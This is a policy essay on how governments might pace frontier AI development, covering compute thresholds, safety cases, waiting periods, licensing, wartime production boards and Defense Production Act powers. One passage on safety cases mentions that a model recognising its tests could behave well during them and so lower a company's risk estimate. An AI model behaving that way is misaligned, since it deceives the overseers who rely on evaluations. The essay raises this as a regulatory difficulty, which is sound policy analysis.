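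A company trying to stay under a limit could also leave out training text that resembled the test, making its model appear less capable than it is. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they do not have its code. A government agency could reduce both problems by running its own secret texts on many subjects through every company's models and measuring loss per character, so that different ways of dividing text into tokens would not affect the results. The agency would still need to test the finished models' abilities in hacking, biology and AI research.

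Any fixed threshold can become outdated. A critic quoted by Hot Air complains that sample legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 FLOPs, when the leading models now use about 10^27. If this is correct, the definition would cover developers using 1 percent of the compute of the leading models, including some developers far smaller than Anthropic. Amodei says that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. A low threshold would not by itself contradict him, since the burden depends on what the law requires of the companies it covers, but it would make it harder to keep the burden mainly on frontier companies.

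Congress is usually slow to update technical thresholds. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The usual solution is for Congress to state a threshold's purpose and let an agency revise the number. This keeps the rule current but gives the agency more power.

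### Safety cases and a risk limit

A regulator could also require companies to submit a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The burden of proof would then fall on the company, and the regulator would not have to choose the tests. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms prepare safety cases in several countries. For AI, the government would set the highest acceptable risk of a catastrophe, and a company would have to show that the risk from training or using its next model stayed below that limit.

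*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability get built, and concentrates on minimizing existential risk. A risk limit suits that aim because it limits risk directly, whereas compute and perplexity are only proxies for it. A risk limit also stays useful longer than a benchmark, since the company has to deal with whatever new dangers its latest model brings.

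Even in theory, a limit on each company's risk has to be set carefully, because the total risk grows with the number of companies. If each of five companies is allowed a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a catastrophe each year, the industry's total risk could reach about 1 in 2,000 a year. A government that wants to limit the total has to divide it among the companies and lower each company's share when a new competitor enters.

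The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to calculate such a probability for a frontier model. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of thousands of valves, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. A company could get under the limit by choosing optimistic assumptions, and a model that recognised its tests could lower the estimate by behaving well during them. Regulators would need their own experts to challenge the company's argument. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to do this, using hostile reviewers to look for flaws in one another's safety cases, before anyone uses the next stage of models.

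For now, a precise numerical limit would probably give false confidence. The written argument could still be useful, because the company must name the safeguards it relies on, and an embedded evaluator can check whether they exist.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Amodei compares his proposed waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. During the wait, the rule would only bar a company from using a new model to make future models more capable. The company could still test the model and use it for exempt safety work.

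How much this slows a company depends on how much it would lose by relying on its previous model for a while. The following example is only an illustration. A company produces a new frontier model every 120 days, and has to wait 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, before the newest one may help with research. Let s be the fraction of research speed that the company loses without it. Over a wait of W days, the company falls sW days behind, so the next model takes

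120 + sW days

| Research speed lost without the newest model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 days | 123 days | 135 days |
| 80% | 120 days | 131 days | 180 days |

The 75-day wait reduces the company's output from 3.0 models a year to 2.7 if the newest model contributes little, and to 2.0 if it does most of the work. The smaller effect is probably closer to present conditions. The near-doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR found came with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Losing all that help would therefore cut the speed by about half, and losing only the newest model would cut it by less, because the previous Claude can also write code. In the example, the wait would add fewer than 38 days.

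The wait has a much larger effect if AI takes over research completely. Suppose s is 1 and each new model takes half as long as its predecessor to build the next, so the research takes 120 days, then 60, 30 and 15. Without a rule, the company would produce four models in 225 days. With a 75-day wait each time, the same four would take 525 days, and generations would always be at least 75 days apart, however capable the models became. Real companies would run into other limits, such as the supply of chips. Still, as Amodei's comparison suggests, the rule would have little effect on ordinary progress but would greatly slow a runaway.

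Anthropic's voluntary 14-day delay applies to each newly trained model that "advances the frontier". It exempts alignment, security and safety work, and may become longer. Amodei calls it an experiment, and The Straits Times reports his view that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Two weeks is little time to study a model, but extra time can be useful. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues during its separate delay in pretraining.

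The obvious way for a company to get around the rule is to classify capability research as safety research, which is exempt. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research belongs in each category, and no outsider checks its decisions. The two can be hard to separate, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful. If the rule were law, evaluators embedded in the companies could inspect the records of which model did which work and decide the doubtful cases.

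Companies could also divide a large advance into steps too small to count as "significantly more capable". A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that had completed a wait, rather than with the previous version. Companies could also use a model before its training officially ended, so the law should cover partly trained versions. Even an honest company would lose less time than the table suggests, because it would save work that did not need the newest model, such as collecting data, for the waiting period.

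### Licences and the power to block

All of these rules need some penalty. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue may treat a fine as just another expense, so Amodei wants an agency that can stop a model. A licensing law would bar companies from training or releasing a frontier model until the agency gave permission, so a slow agency would delay every company. The alternative is to let companies go ahead unless the agency objects, which means they can proceed if it is too slow or understaffed to act. Amodei's outline mostly describes this power to object, although mandatory testing before release could work much like a licence.

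CAISI would need legal authority and more staff to block a model without its developer's consent. It would also need a way to learn about models that companies do not intend to release, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by keeping its best model for internal research.

Officials could also abuse the power to block. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the "kill switch". An administration could delay a company's model because its chief executive had criticised the president, or quickly approve a friendly company's model. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head the president appoints and can dismiss, so it would not be well protected from such pressure.

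But the government already has a power of this kind, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June. A statute could narrow this discretion if it required the agency to publish its thresholds, decide by a deadline, give written reasons and defend them before a judge. The statute would help only if Congress also stopped officials from using the older powers to get around those limits. Regulatory capture would still be a danger.

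Some lawmakers consider a power to block models one at a time too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Someone would have to decide which systems were too powerful, so the ban would face the same measurement problem as OpenAI's limit. If the ban were permanent, though, no agency would need to set the pace of development beyond the limit.

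### Whether the work would move abroad

No American law would bind Chinese developers, although ChinaTalk expects that American companies would lose only part of their lead under such limits. American companies might also try to avoid the limits by training their models in another country.

Congress could prevent much of this by applying the rule to the company instead of the data centre. OpenAI would then face the same limit in Norway or the United Arab Emirates as in Texas. If it moved its headquarters as well, the United States could still require any company selling frontier models in the country to comply, much as the EU does for its own market. Few companies would give up the American market to train a model a few months sooner.

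Moving abroad would also take time. A frontier company needs hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and a building with enough electricity to run them. The United States already tracks these chips through its export controls. If a limit were meant to last a year, moving might take longer than waiting it out. A permanent limit would give companies and investors much more reason to build elsewhere, so it would depend more on other countries adopting similar rules.

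## How American governments managed industrial rivalry in two world wars

The US government has managed competition in other industries, though nobody has yet tried a legal limit on the pace of AI development. In both world wars, federal boards told rival companies what to make first and helped them share patents. In 1942, one board stopped every American carmaker from building cars for civilians. The companies remained separate, and most competed again afterwards. However, the boards existed chiefly to raise output, and they usually restricted one product to free its steel, factories and workers for another.

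### The War Industries Board

In 1917, the Army, the Navy and the Allied governments bid against one another for American goods. The War Industries Board, created that July, was supposed to coordinate the buying. It achieved little until March 1918, when President Wilson strengthened it and put the financier Bernard Baruch in charge.

Baruch's board ranked orders by urgency, from class AA down to class D, and factories had to fill higher-ranked orders first. The board had weak legal powers, but a company that defied it could lose its supply of coal or railroad cars. Officials also negotiated prices with whole industries. In September 1917, steelmakers agreed to charge 3.25 cents a pound for steel plates, which had recently cost about 11 cents a pound on the open market. The price had to be high enough to keep the least efficient mills in business, so it gave efficient producers such as U.S.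 Steel large profits.

The board dealt with each industry through a section staffed largely by businessmen, and the industry's competing companies chose a committee to represent them. Officials who knew the trade could settle matters quickly, but they were also likely to sympathise with their former colleagues.

In August 1918, the War Industries Board told carmakers to cut passenger-car production by about half and to move entirely to war work by 1 January 1919. The war ended in November, so the complete stop never took effect.

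Two aircraft companies, Wright-Martin and Curtiss, held the industry's most important patents, and other manufacturers feared lawsuits and high royalties. In July 1917, with the government's encouragement, the manufacturers formed an association that licensed its members' patents to all of them. Members paid $200 for each aircraft they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to Curtiss until each had received $2 million. The attorney general concluded that this patent pool was lawful. American production rose from about 2,000 aircraft in 1917 to 14,000 in 1918, but huge military orders explain much of the increase, and some historians doubt that patents had been limiting production.

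The pool lasted until a court decree dissolved it in 1975. The Justice Department had sued three years earlier, arguing that companies had less reason to invent if they had to share the results with competitors. In Gan's model of the AI race, companies that had to publish their findings immediately would likewise spend less on capability research. But sharing patents did not stop progress in aviation, since aircraft improved enormously between 1917 and 1975.

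### The National Recovery Administration

In 1933, the government tried managing competition in peacetime through the new National Recovery Administration, run by General Hugh Johnson, who had represented the Army on the War Industries Board. The agency's supporters blamed "destructive" competition for a spiral of falling prices and wages in the Great Depression. Congress therefore let each industry write a code of fair competition, which bound every company in the industry once the president approved it. Companies that followed a code were exempt from antitrust law.

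Trade associations wrote most of the more than 500 codes. Many set minimum prices or forbade companies to sell below cost. The cotton textile code limited each mill to two 40-hour shifts a week, which resembles a cap on training compute because it restricted how much competitors could use machines they already owned.

Industrial production rose by more than half between March and July 1933, partly because companies hurried to produce goods before the codes raised their costs. By the end of the year, it had fallen back by roughly a fifth. The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian estimate that the codes and similar later policies kept prices and wages well above competitive levels and greatly delayed the recovery. The economist Gauti Eggertsson argues that higher prices helped at the time by ending expectations of deflation. All three accept that the codes raised prices, as a cartel would.

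The codes were also hard to enforce, and many companies quietly undercut the minimum prices. A review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported in 1934 that the codes favoured large firms over small ones. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously struck the system down. The case concerned a Brooklyn poultry business convicted of breaking its industry's code. The Court held that Congress had given away its lawmaking power without setting a standard to guide its use, and that Congress could not regulate such a local business in this way.

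An AI law would raise the greatest constitutional problem if it let the leading companies write rules for everyone else. The Schiff–Banks bill raises less of a problem because its exemption would protect companies that agree to slow down without binding those that refuse. A rule that applied to every company would be constitutionally safer if Congress defined the limit's purpose and left only the details to an agency.

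The oil companies that lost the *Socony* case in 1940 had begun their scheme to support petrol prices under the oil industry's code, and they continued it after *Schechter* ended the code's legal force. If an AI exemption ended suddenly, companies that continued their agreements could end up in the same position.

### The War Production Board

In January 1942, President Roosevelt gave control of American war production to the War Production Board. Donald Nelson, a former executive at the retailer Sears, held all the board's powers, and the other members only advised him. Nelson left most purchasing to the Army and Navy and concentrated on deciding who could have scarce materials.

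He inherited a system of priority ratings like Baruch's. The original ratings were A, B and C, each divided into ten grades. Military officials did not want to be blamed for delays, so they gave the top rating to one contract after another, and contractors passed the rating on to their suppliers. The government added higher grades, up to AAA, but too many contracts received those as well. ibiblio's *Defensive War*, part of an official history, reports that a high rating became little more than a "hunting license" for materials. In the first six months of 1942, the government placed over $100 billion in contracts, more than the economy had ever produced in a year.

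Ratings failed because they put orders in a queue without limiting the length of the queue. The Controlled Materials Plan fixed this by rationing steel, copper and aluminium, which almost every weapon needed. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe how it worked:

1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Navy, estimated how much of each metal it needed.
2. The War Production Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
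3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed numbered allotments on to their suppliers with their orders. A mill that received one had to honour it.
5. The mills reported their shipments to the board. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

A shipyard allotted 1,000 tons of steel could give 100 tons to a boilermaker, but then had only 900 left for itself. Under the old system, it could have given the boilermaker a top rating without giving up anything.

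Many historians credit the plan with America's success in war production. American munitions output nearly doubled, from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. But the plan went into full operation only on 1 July 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943), and Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that this was too late to explain the increase. In their account, new factories took time to build, and markets did much of the coordinating. They also point out that the plan controlled less than its predecessor, which had covered many more materials and tried to set each manufacturer's share from Washington.

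The argument about timing is strong. It doesn't settle whether the plan prevented shortages later in the war, but it is a reason to be cautious about citing the War Production Board as proof that central planning raises output. For AI, the more useful lesson may be that officials found it easier to track a few essential inputs than thousands of finished products.

### How the government stopped car production

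Besides deciding who got materials, the board issued about 350 limitation orders, which restricted or banned the manufacture of particular goods. The order that stopped civilian car production is the nearest precedent for a common limit on AI companies, because it applied to all carmakers at once.

It followed nine months of weaker measures. In the spring of 1941, each carmaker agreed to cut its 1942 production by a fifth, according to Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit*. The industry was having an excellent year, and, according to EBSCO, executives feared losing civilian customers if they converted their factories. The government was divided. A 1941 newspaper column archived by Utah Digital Newspapers claims that the Army wanted an immediate cut of at least half, but that the Office of Production Management, the War Production Board's predecessor, did nothing for months. William Knudsen, who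 led that office, had previously run General Motors.

In July, Leon Henderson, who headed a rival agency responsible for prices and civilian supply, ordered a 50 percent cut in car production. The two agencies compromised. As Time reported, Knudsen told 18 carmakers to reduce production by an average of 26.5 percent for four months and by 50 percent over the model year, to 2.15 million cars. The smaller initial cut gave the companies time to adjust, but it also let them use scarce metal on cars for longer.

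After the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December, the government took 44 days to order an end to car production, which months of negotiation had not achieved. The War Production Board's *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942) lists a ban on sales of new cars from 1 January and an order of 20 January that prohibited production from 1 February. Rosie the Riveter's *Rationing on the Homefront* gives 22 February as the last official day of production, so the companies evidently had some time to finish their remaining cars.

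Americans bought an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941. Sales fell to under 223,000 in 1942 and to 139 in 1943, according to San Jose State University's *U.S. Economic Productivity 1941-1944*. Workers also lost their jobs while factories converted to war production. In January 1942, Roosevelt asked Congress for $300 million to support them, Papers Past's *War Industries* reports.

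The executives had mainly feared that a company that stopped making cars would lose its customers to one that continued. A simultaneous ban removed that danger. Government orders for tanks, engines and aircraft also compensated the carmakers, which went on to produce about a fifth of the country's war material.

The first company to restart production could take customers from the rest, so the board set quotas for each company in 1945. Time lists the totals up to March 1946, including 285,288 cars for General Motors, 148,905 for Chrysler and 119,730 for Ford. Those three received 80 percent of the total, although they had sold about 90 percent of American cars before the war. The board had deliberately given smaller companies large enough quotas to produce economically.

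An AI pause would need a similar decision about when companies could resume. If every company resumed on the same day, the leaders would probably keep their positions. If each resumed when its safeguards were ready, a smaller company could overtake them by doing its safety work faster. That would reward safety, but it would also give each company a reason to claim too soon that it was ready.

### Antitrust immunity by certificate

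An order from the board did not raise an antitrust problem, because the companies were obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another. But officials also wanted companies to cooperate in ways that no order required. Hamilton's *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency* describes the solution that the Justice Department adopted in April 1941. Hamilton led the department's work on antitrust and national defence, so he is partly defending his own policy.

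Committees of competitors could advise a defence agency, but only the agency could decide. The agency had to clear the general plan with the Justice Department and put each request to companies in writing. The department promised not to prosecute companies that complied in good faith, but kept the right to seek an injunction if a plan turned out to harm the public. Under this procedure, companies reduced car production before the ban, used less tin and cork, and shared aircraft patents.

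The promise came only from the Justice Department, so a customer could still sue. Congress addressed this in June 1942 with section 12 of the Small Business Mobilization Act. After consulting the attorney general, Nelson could certify that an act was "requisite to the prosecution of the war", and nobody could then bring a criminal or civil case over it under federal antitrust law (U.S. Congress, 1942). Section 12 also covered "the omission to do any act", so it could protect an agreement to hold something back.

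The Schiff–Banks bill has a similar purpose but gives the government much less control.

| | 1942 law | Schiff–Banks bill, for agreements to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the conduct | Nelson, by written request or approval | Nobody; the companies send a notice |
| What justifies it | The needs of the war | The companies' exclusive purpose of reducing AI security risks |
| Private lawsuits | Barred | Allowed, but companies have a defence if they prove their purpose |
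| What the public learns | Every certificate, and the details when the attorney general thinks this serves the public interest | Nothing, because notices are confidential |
| When it ends | Six months after the war, or earlier if Congress or the president decides | No expiry date |

The attorney general also had to report to Congress on the certificates at least every 120 days. Nelson could withdraw a certificate, but companies stayed protected for what they had already done in reliance on it. A published certificate of this kind could replace the confidential notice in the Schiff–Banks bill.

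The mechanism's weakness is that it depends entirely on the official who signs the certificates. A president who opposed pacing would appoint someone who never certified a slowdown. Congress repealed section 12 in July 1947, according to the U.S. Code (2011), and gave outstanding certificates six more months. The Defense Production Act of 1950 contains the successor to section 12.

### Rubber and penicillin

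The wartime programmes that pooled technical knowledge are closer to the safety collaborations that AI companies want. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90 percent of its natural rubber supply, which it needed for tyres, aircraft and ships. In 1941, American companies had produced only 231 tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber.

Commercial agreements were part of the reason. Standard Oil of New Jersey controlled American patents on the most promising type of synthetic rubber, obtained through a partnership with the German company IG Farben. Hamilton lists synthetic rubber among the materials whose production companies had restricted through collusion. Antitrust enforcement helped make cooperation possible. In March 1942, Standard Oil settled an antitrust case by paying a fine and agreeing to license its rubber patents without royalties during the war.

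In December 1941, Standard Oil and the four largest tyre makers (Goodyear, Firestone, Goodrich and U.S. Rubber) signed an agreement, under government supervision, to share patents and technical information. They adopted a common recipe for synthetic rubber, so rubber from any plant could go to any factory. The government spent about $700 million on the plants, which it owned and the companies operated. By 1945 the industry was making about 70,000 tons a month.

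The programme was better at increasing production than at inventing. It continued after the war, and later studies found that several of the most important advances came from companies working outside the pool. A company that had to share its discoveries with competitors had good reason to do its most promising work elsewhere. AI companies that agreed to share all their capability research might also do some of it outside the agreement.

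The government preserved more competition in penicillin production. British scientists had shown that the drug worked but could make only tiny amounts. In 1941, they shared their knowledge with a federal laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, whose researchers found a better growing medium and improved strains of the mould. Federal officials encouraged drug companies including Merck, Squibb and Pfizer to exchange research results. In 1943, the War Production Board considered more than 175 companies, chose 21 to produce penicillin and gave them priority for building materials.

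The companies shared basic findings but competed on production methods and kept some know-how secret. Pfizer concentrated on growing the mould in deep tanks instead of shallow vessels, and in 1944 it opened a large plant that used this method. The government also paid for a major effort to synthesize penicillin chemically, but this produced almost nothing useful during the war. Because officials had supported several approaches, the failure did not delay the drug.

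American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. The price of a dose fell from $20 in 1943 to 55 cents in 1946.

Penicillin is the more encouraging model for AI safety. Companies could share ways to contain agents or detect deception, as the drug companies shared strains and growth media, and still compete to build the best product. But each drug company wanted to make more penicillin, so learning from the others helped its own business. A slowdown would require AI companies to do less than they want to, and shared knowledge alone gives them no reason to accept that.

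### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020, the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, which used public money to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The government supported six main candidates rather than choosing a winner in advance. The candidates used three technologies, with two companies working on each. Some companies received money for research and factories, while the government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

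Companies began manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and the government bore much of the cost if they did not. The companies still had to test the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers and convince the Food and Drug Administration, which authorised the first two in December, about seven months after the announcement. Most of the time saved came from taking financial risks, such as building factories early, rather than from skipping the main safety trials.

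In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye argues that the government should do for AI what it did for COVID-19 vaccines. He writes that he is certain the right effort could produce, within one year, an AI system that compresses ten years of research progress into one, but he gives no evidence for this. A regulator could judge whether the vaccines were safe, but nobody has an equally reliable test for such an AI system.

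Warp Speed's method of paying companies could still help with pacing. Each of several vaccine makers could expect a large order if its product met the standard, even if a competitor finished first. If government contracts for every AI company with adequate safeguards halved the winner's prize in Gan's model, the racing hurdle with three companies would fall from about 8.3 to 4.5 percent a month, so each company would accept more delay for the sake of safety.

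Contracts that large would be very expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of about $151 billion, and the prize they are competing for may be worth much more. Government purchases would probably change their behaviour only slightly, for example by making a strong safety record worth a few billion dollars.

### What wartime coordination cost

Large companies gained the most from the wartime system. Hamilton notes that before the United States entered the war, 56 corporations held almost three-quarters of the value of its defence contracts. Over the whole war, the 100 largest contractors received about two-thirds. Military buyers found it easier to place one large order than many small ones, and the large companies' contracts came with high priority ratings. A small manufacturer of toasters or toys could lose its supply of metal without getting any war work.

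In the same 1942 law that created the antitrust certificates, Congress set up a Smaller War Plants Corporation, with $150 million in capital, to help small factories. Congress accepted that the government might have to pay these factories more per item than large ones. The corporation's capital was tiny compared with the $100 billion of contracts the government placed in the first half of that year.

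The board also depended on "dollar-a-year men", executives who worked for the government at a nominal salary while their companies kept paying them. Nelson told Congress that he could not organise production without them. To limit conflicts of interest, he barred them from making decisions about their own companies and from running the branches that oversaw their own industries. As a result, according to ibiblio, many branches had leaders who knew little about the industries they supervised. In March 1942, one businessman resigned from the board in protest at how slowly it was converting civilian industries to war work, and the public outcry led to a rush of new limitation orders.

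An agency that set limits for AI companies would face the same choice between expertise and independence. Nelson's rules for the board's more than 750 industry committees could help. They required members to represent companies of different sizes, denied them confidential information, and limited the committees to giving advice.

Emergency decisions could also shape an industry long afterwards. In April 1942, officials and the railway industry's advisory committee decided which builders would make which types of locomotive, according to UtahRails' *War Production Board*. General Motors continued to make diesel engines for long-distance freight while its main competitors concentrated on other types, and it dominated the diesel market for decades after the war. General Motors was already ahead, so the allocation does not fully explain its success, but competitors lost years when they might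 have caught up. An AI agency that let one company continue while it held others back could have the same effect much sooner, because AI models change faster than locomotives.

### Which wartime conditions hold for AI

The wartime boards and a pacing agency would differ most in purpose. The boards wanted more of almost everything that mattered to the war, and they judged themselves by how much was produced. Gropman writes in *Industrial Mobilization* that, at peak production, the United States was making almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies combined. A pacing agency would want companies to produce something later than they could. If it succeeded, the main benefit would be avoiding a catastrophe, which is much harder to show to voters than new tanks.

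People who cite these boards as a model for AI often also want to speed up its development. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* proposes a national AGI consortium, based partly on the War Production Board, to help the United States beat China. The essay says that private firms kept operational control during the war. This describes how they ran their factories, but omits the hundreds of orders that banned them from making certain goods. The essay also makes a more modest proposal for joint funding of AI evaluation and alignment research, which could make companies safer without requiring any of them to slow down.

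In 1942 the government could also compensate the companies it restricted. At its peak, the war took more than a third of American economic output, so the government could offer a carmaker enough orders to fill its factories. AI companies earn most of their money from private customers. A limit on capability research would let them keep selling their current models, as Larsen and Dean intend with their compute cap, but the government has no obvious equivalent of tank orders to offer a company that gives up its chance to lead the field.

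Wartime inspectors could count cars, and nobody could hide a car factory. Inspectors today cannot count AI capability in the same way, but they can count advanced chips, which come from even fewer suppliers than steel did. The government could therefore use allotments to control how many chips each company received. But a chip, unlike a ton of steel, can be reused, so an allotment would not stop a company from switching its chips from serving customers to training a new model.

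After Pearl Harbor, nearly everyone agreed on the enemy. Only one member of Congress voted against war with Japan, and ibiblio reports that the board had no serious problem enforcing its rules, partly because most industrialists were eager to help. The AI companies and the administration share a rival in China, but that rivalry pushes them to go faster, and they disagree about the danger that would justify slowing down. American carmakers also did not have to worry about foreign competitors during the car ban, because German and Japanese cars would not be sold in America in 1943. By contrast, a Chinese AI company could keep improving its models while American companies waited.

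Finally, the wartime controls had a natural end. Carmakers could accept losing their market for a few years because they expected to get it back after the war. Limits on AI development would have no such end point, and researchers may never agree that the danger is over. A law could set an expiry date, but if safety research had not caught up by then, Congress would have to choose between extending the limit and letting the race resume.

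## Emergency powers over AI companies today

The wartime boards are gone, but the president still has some of their powers under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. He can put government orders ahead of private ones, pay companies to produce more, and approve agreements between competitors that might otherwise break antitrust law. He has no general authority to run an industry. Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those four included the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages.

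### Priority orders, allocations and information

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and perform it before its other work. The Commerce Department manages this with two ratings. A company must fill "DX" orders before "DO" orders, and "DO" orders before unrated orders. The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, so most are routine. If the Army placed a rated order for cloud computing, the provider would have to serve the Army first, even if OpenAI had already reserved the same chips. OpenAI probably could not win damages for the delay, because section 707 protects companies from liability for complying with an order.

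Rated orders are less useful for changing how a model behaves. Under Commerce's regulations, a company may normally refuse an order if the customer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is a regular term of sale, and that it does not sell a version of Claude without the usual refusals. A company may also refuse to supply something it makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years, which might cover an internal research model. Commerce can override these grounds for refusal. But Title I excludes employment contracts, so the president cannot make a company's researchers stay to fill an order the company has been forced to accept.

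The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks national defense requires. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country, so an allocation can hold goods back as well as direct them to a buyer. A president worried about AI might therefore try to limit the share of advanced chips that companies use for capability research. But to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs in another way without causing real hardship in that market. That test suits a shortage of chips for the military, but it fits badly if the military has all the chips it needs and the president wants companies to do less research with the rest.

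The Act also lets the president demand any information he considers necessary to administer it. Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, used this power to make AI developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. A president could issue a similar order, without waiting for Congress, to collect the records of computing power that a limit on pace would require. The maximum fine for refusing is only $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), although a wilful refusal can also lead to a year in prison.

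### Public money

Under Title III, the president can use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of goods needed for national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* adds that the government may buy equipment and install it in private factories. For AI, this could mean secure data centres or facilities where government scientists test models.

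The government would struggle to influence the pace of AI with this money. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal year 2027, which is less than 2 percent of the roughly $1.6 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spend on computing power. Owning shares might give the government more influence. In July 2025, the Pentagon used Title III to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and was set to become its largest shareholder. The Act does not explicitly allow stock purchases.

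### Whether the Act is in force

In early December 2026 the Act was in force, but most of it was due to expire within days. Congress had moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December in a stopgap spending law, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The Act had lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and limit the president's use of Title I priorities to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would not stop a president who wanted to direct AI companies, since he can declare a national emergency himself. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but the Senate had no version of it in August. Congress used the annual defence bill to extend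 the Act in December 2025, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the future of this year's defence bill uncertain.

Section 708, which covers agreements between companies, is one of four sections that remain law if the rest of the Defense Production Act lapses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The section that defines "national defense" is not one of the four, so after a lapse companies might have to argue about what the term means in a section 708 agreement.

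### How a section 708 agreement works

Section 708 lets competitors cooperate under government supervision, with a defence against antitrust suits. It requires several steps:

1. **A finding.** The president finds that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*. He can then consult companies about an agreement.
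2. **Delegation.** He may hand the task only to an official in a Senate-confirmed position. That official needs the attorney general's approval before consulting companies, and the attorney general must first consult the FTC.
3. **Supervised meetings.** The official chairs the meetings that draft the agreement, and representatives of the attorney general and the FTC attend. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript. The public may attend unless the subject is confidential.
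4. **Two written decisions.** The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved by a less anticompetitive agreement, or with no agreement at all. The government publishes this finding and sends the agreement to Congress.
5. **Monitoring.** The attorney general and the FTC check how the companies carry out the agreement. The attorney general can change or end it at any time.
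6. **The defence.** A company sued under federal or state antitrust law must prove that it followed the agreement and the rules, and that the government actively supervised the agreement. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.
7. **Expiry.** The agreement ends after five years unless officials repeat the two written decisions.

A company sued by a customer for breach of contract can also use an agreement as a defence if action under the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. An AI company that postponed a promised model might need this defence as much as the antitrust one.

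During the Covid-19 pandemic, manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies needed to discuss who had masks, who needed them and who could make more, but competitors who discuss supply and customers risk an antitrust suit. Trump delegated his section 708 powers to the health and homeland security secretaries in March 2020, and FEMA held a public meeting on a draft agreement in May. According to FEMA, the agreement took effect on 17 August 2020 and would expire five years later. It was only a framework, and FEMA and the companies then wrote separate plans of action for particular goods, such as protective equipment.

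The process took almost five months, even in an emergency when everyone wanted more masks. The Justice Department moved faster in April 2020, taking only days to issue a letter that cleared a joint effort by five medical distributors.

Trump used section 708 again in June 2026, so that munitions makers could work with the Pentagon on production bottlenecks. He based his finding on fragile supply chains and limited production capacity (Edwards, 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*). Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that this step took nine months to prepare. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the official responsible said publicly that he had been working on an agreement since about September. If an AI agreement took five to nine months, it would use up most of the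 6 to 12 months in which Amodei thought a swarm of agents might become capable of causing a catastrophe.

### What an AI agreement could cover

The case for a section 708 agreement is strongest for shared security work. The Act's definition of national defense includes "critical infrastructure protection", and AI agents that can break into Hugging Face might also be able to break into a power company. The finding requires only that conditions "may" pose a direct threat. Under such an agreement, the companies could share signs of attack, fixes for their test environments and methods for detecting distillation.

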